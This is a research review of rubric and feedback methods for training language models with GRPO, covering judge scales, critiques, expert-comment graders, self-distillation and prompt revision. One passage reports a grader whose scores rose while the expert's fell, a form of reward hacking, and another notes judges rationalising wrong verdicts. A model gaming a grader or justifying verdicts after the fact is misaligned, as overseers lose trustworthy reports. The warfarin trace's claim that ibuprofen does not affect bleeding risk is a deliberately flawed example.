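When all the traces in a group get the same verdict on a criterion, that criterion has no effect on training, whatever its weight. GRPO compares each trace's reward with the group's average, and the criterion changes both by the same amount. This happens, for example, when a criterion requires mentioning that black stools need urgent attention and none of the traces does.

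*RuACT* (2026) examined 122,768 cases from the medical training of Qwen3-4B, each pairing one question with one criterion. Every response failed the criterion in 25.19% of cases and every response passed in 35.69%, so 60.88% of cases contributed nothing.

Criteria that every response fails need a different remedy from criteria that every response passes. For 100 criteria that no response had met, putting the criterion in the prompt raised the pass rate from 1.13% to 91.25%, while general advice to do well raised it only to 3.38%. The model could do what the criterion required but almost never did so unprompted, and repeated scores of zero didn't show it what was missing. Where every response passed, a finer-grained judge still found differences in quality for 71% of the criteria. A graded score, or several narrower criteria, can make those differences usable in training.

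RuACT splits a criterion that every response passes into narrower ones. When no response passes a criterion, it trains the model to write more like it does when shown that criterion. Across four medical and scientific tests, models trained with RuACT averaged 59.12%, compared with 56.52% for ordinary GRPO. Language models wrote the narrower criteria and measured the differences in quality, so some of those differences may not matter to an expert.

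### Whether yes-or-no verdicts are more reliable

A common argument for binary criteria is that judges apply them more consistently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, offer some evidence. Their software grades each criterion in a separate call to the judge and accepts yes-or-no criteria, graded scales and unordered categories. They tested it on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge:

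| Criterion type | Exact match with the reference label | Within one step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no (factual accuracy) | 87.0% | not applicable |
| Graded (four criteria, including helpfulness and naturalness) | 38% to 58% | 85% to 93% |

The gap in exact matches exaggerates the advantage of the yes-or-no format, because a judge guessing at random is right half the time with two options and less often with more. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was lower for factual accuracy (0.642), a yes-or-no criterion, than for naturalness (0.719), a graded one. The two values aren't strictly comparable, though, because the graded version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The test also had only one yes-or-no criterion, and factual accuracy may be easier to judge than helpfulness. Rao and Callison-Burch say that the results don't rank the formats.

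The choice of judge made a bigger difference than the choice of scale, so changing the scale won't make up for a weak judge. In a second run, with a few worked examples in the prompt, Gemini-3-Flash matched 60.4% of all labels, while a small Llama model matched only 19.4%, with a kappa of about zero.

For graded scales, the number of levels seems to matter. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numeric ranges and found that people and language models agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. It also reports that near-perfect reliability in pooled results can hide much weaker reliability on individual tasks. It didn't compare graded scales with yes-or-no verdicts. A direct test would have the same judges apply the same criteria to the same traces in both formats, and neither study did that.

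Even a consistent grade can be hard to interpret. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compared rubric scores for long data analyses with a program's check of the results. In the top tenth of rubric scores, 34.2% of the analyses passed the check, and across the middle of the range the pass rate rose and fell irregularly. Different models' analyses also received different scores even when their results were equally good. The difference between a score of 0.55 and one of 0.65 may therefore mean very little.

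Rao and Callison-Burch recommend matching the format to what the criterion measures. A binary verdict loses little information for a criterion such as "The trace states that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding", which has a natural threshold. How clearly a trace explains the risk is a matter of degree, so any single cut-off between yes and no would be arbitrary.

### What a comment adds to "incorrect"

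Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, measured how much a comment helps a model correct itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on right-or-wrong rewards until it stopped improving, then took the 29% of training questions that it had failed in all four attempts. The model revised its failed solutions after one of three comments:

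| Comment | Questions corrected |
| --- | --- |
| The solution is incorrect | 7.05% |
| The solution is incorrect, and this is the right answer | 6.88% |
| A critique that goes through the solution step by step | 55.37% |

Giving the model the right answer made no difference. The model already had evidence that its solution might be wrong, and the answer alone didn't help it work out a correct one. The critiques did help, even though only about 60% of them were valid. Some of the benefit may come from the critic's mathematical ability, because a step-by-step critique can include corrected calculations that the model then copies.

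Zhang and colleagues use a simple example to argue for telling a model where its error is. Suppose a solution has five steps with ten options for each. If the model learns only whether the whole solution is right, it may need up to 100,000 (10⁵) attempts. If it learns which step went wrong first, it can fix the steps one at a time, in at most 50 (5 × 10) attempts. The argument assumes that the critiques are correct. It doesn't require them to be in prose, since a yes or no for every step would locate the first error just as well. Prose becomes necessary when the model needs information about what kind of mistake it made or what to write instead.

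In the training method Critique-GRPO, when every attempt at a question fails, the model revises its attempts after reading critiques. Some of the revisions join the original attempts in the group, which restores the contrast that is missing when all attempts fail. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on eight reasoning tests was about 4.5 points higher than with GRPO. In a version where the model critiqued its own work, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition was 16.7 points higher, an impressive gain but one that amounts to five of the 30 problems.

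### Improving the grader with an expert's comments

Training may need a hundred thousand responses or more, too many for experts to comment on each one. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) therefore used expert comments on a small share of responses to improve a cheaper grader, which then supplied the rewards. The paper trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research. The "expert" was a stronger model in both cases, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The grader started as a copy of the model being trained.

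Each method's result is the share of the performance gap it recovered, where 0% is the untrained model and 100% is a model trained directly on the expert's scores.

| What the grader had from the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expert's instructions, no comments | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric based on the expert's comments | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
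| Further training on full comments and scores | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The rubric clearly helped with the stories. For the research plans it did no better than the plain instructions, so a capable grader may gain little from having the expert's standards spelled out. In both settings, nearly all the improvement came from the first version of the rubric. Training the grader on comments produced much larger gains.

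Ye and Benton also trained a grader for the stories on the expert's scores alone. In every round it became unreliable within 200 training steps, meaning its scores kept rising while the expert's fell. The grader trained on full comments was far more reliable. Another version, trained on the comments without the scores, did as well as one trained on both, each recovering about 80% of the gap. This is the clearest evidence here that comments contain useful information that scores leave out. But the score-only grader also produced its number directly, without first reasoning in writing, and that difference may explain part of the comment-trained graders' advantage.

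These results may not carry over to reasoning traces with a reference analysis. The story task had no reference, so the grader had to learn the standard from the comments, but a reference analysis already contains much of the standard. A human expert's comments would probably also be less uniform than a model's, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

### Training a model directly on text

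Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use comments to train the model that writes the responses. Their starting point is that users want a good first answer and usually won't write a critique. Ordinary training over two attempts, with a comment in between, improved the second attempt but hardly changed the first. They propose two ways to carry the benefit over:

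- In self-distillation, the model answers, reads a comment and revises. Training then makes good revisions more likely as first answers to the original question.
- In feedback modelling, the model also learns to predict the comment, which gives it practice at recognising its own mistakes.

In self-distillation, a helpful comment can remove the training signal if the program compares revisions only with each other. If each revision succeeds 90% of the time, all eight in a group succeed about 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and their advantages are then zero. Song and colleagues avoid this by comparing revisions with the average first attempt. They report that both methods beat ordinary GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

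A rubric can also take the place of the comment. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student gets only the question and writes a response. The teacher, a frozen copy, also gets the rubric. At each word of the student's response, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. If the rubric requires a mention of the bleeding risk, the teacher gives the start of a warning a higher probability at a suitable point, and the student gradually learns to do the same without the rubric. No judge gives a verdict, and the training signal applies to every word instead of the response as a whole.

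The results were about the same as with a score, which Rezaei and colleagues call parity. Averaged over four models, the share of criteria met rose by 6.1 points in medicine, compared with 5.9 for GRPO, and by 4.9 points in science, compared with 4.5. But less judging was needed than with GRPO, which took about a million calls to the judge for the medical training and 1.6 million for science. GRPO's judge was GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger judge GRPO sometimes had the better results.

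Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, report a small advantage for a similar method, Rubric-Conditioned Self-Distillation. A first model learns to write a rubric from the question alone, and a teacher given that rubric then guides the student. The method averaged 70.6 over six science and reasoning tests, compared with 69.2 for GRPO and 69.6 for GRPO with rubric scores. But on the test set that goes with *Rubrics as Rewards*, GRPO with rubric scores did better, at 69.9 against 68.6.

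With these methods, the teacher may refer to the rubric in its reasoning, even when instructed not to. A student trained on that reasoning may then mention criteria it has never seen. Rezaei and colleagues therefore trained only on the final response, which improved their reasoning models' results by 2 to 4 points. A developer who wants to improve the reasoning itself can't exclude it from training.

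### Revising the prompt

A developer can also use comments without changing the model. In Rao and Callison-Burch's peer-review demonstration, a small Llama model reviewed ten papers with one vague line of instructions and scored 0.47 on a ten-criterion rubric. Another model then read which criteria the reviews had failed and revised the instructions, and the score rose to 0.85. With an expert's instructions, the small model scored 0.82. A second judge graded new reviews and gave 0.58 before the revision, 0.74 after it and 0.78 with the expert's instructions. The improvement is therefore more convincing than the claim that the revised instructions match an expert's.

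GEPA, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, has a language model reflect on failures in writing and propose better prompts. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, have a judge compare a new version with the best one so far and explain its choice. The better version survives, and the explanations from all comparisons, including rejected versions, guide the next revision. They tested prompts for Qwen3-8B on four tasks, using scores from GEPA's developers for the other methods:

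| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Feedback Descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions that need several sources | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 60.00 |
| Following instructions | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 38.78 |
| Checking claims against sources | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 60.00 |
| Protecting private information | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 90.90 |

Both comment-based methods beat GRPO on every task with the same number of attempts. But GRPO was a weak baseline here, barely improving on the starting prompt in the first task and doing worse than that prompt in the second, and it might do better with more training. Ye and Benton found much less benefit when they used comments to revise prompts in the same general way. The method recovered none of the performance gap for stories and 25% for research plans. A better prompt can remind a model of something it already knows how to do, such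 as asking what medicines a patient takes, but it probably can't teach the model much that is new.

### A verdict with a quotation and a reason

Comments are more informative than verdicts but harder to trust. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about four in ten critiques were invalid, and a fluent but mistaken comment may push a model away from sound reasoning. A comment can also reveal the reference. If a judge writes "suggest paracetamol instead of ibuprofen", the revised trace will contain that key step, but its higher coverage doesn't show that the model would have found the step alone. An auditor who wants to know how often a model contradicts itself would also have to turn thousands of comments into verdicts.

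A mixed format avoids some of these problems. For each criterion, the judge gives a verdict, quotes the passage that decided it and adds a short reason. Autorubric already requires an explanation that cites evidence with each verdict. Applied to the warfarin trace, the format might look like this:

| Criterion | Verdict | Quotation | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has all five key steps | No | None | The trace mentions neither the stomach lining nor paracetamol. |
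| Free of speculation | No | "His knee pain comes from arthritis." | His message gives no cause. |
| Free of contradiction | No | "A couple of ibuprofen tablets would not affect his risk of bleeding." | The trace also holds that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. |
| Adequate harm analysis | No | "A couple of ibuprofen tablets would not affect his risk of bleeding." | The reassurance undoes the advice to avoid ibuprofen. |

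A program can now count the verdicts and also check that each quotation appears in the trace, which would catch passages the judge misquoted or invented. It can flag two criteria that cite the same sentence, since the score may penalise one mistake twice. A second model can check whether each verdict follows from its reason, as in ConsisGuard. A doctor who disputes a verdict knows which sentence in the trace to read.

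The format works least well for missing steps, because there is no passage to quote. The judge could quote the closest passage instead. For paracetamol, that might be the sentence about ibuprofen gel, and a reviewer could see at once that it doesn't meet the criterion. But the reviewer would have to search the rest of the trace to confirm that it has nothing better.

It is also unclear whether asking for a quotation and a reason makes the verdicts more accurate. On students' chemistry answers, Autorubric's yes-or-no verdicts matched the human graders' in 78.0% of 819 cases, and in 80.7% with five worked examples in the prompt. But every verdict came with a reason, so these figures can't be compared with results for verdicts without one. Rao and Callison-Burch also caution that a model's explanation may be an after-the-fact justification. A judge that has wrongly decided to fail a trace can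 usually find a sentence to quote in support.

Planting flaws in reasoning traces would be a good way to test whether asking a judge for quotations and reasons improves its grading. The same judge could grade the same flawed and sound traces twice, once with bare verdicts and once with quotations and reasons, and researchers could count how often the quotation contains the planted flaw. If the judge catches more flaws with the second format but also fails more sound traces, the format has only made it stricter. To test omissions, researchers would have to delete key steps and check whether the judge identifies the missing step in its reason.
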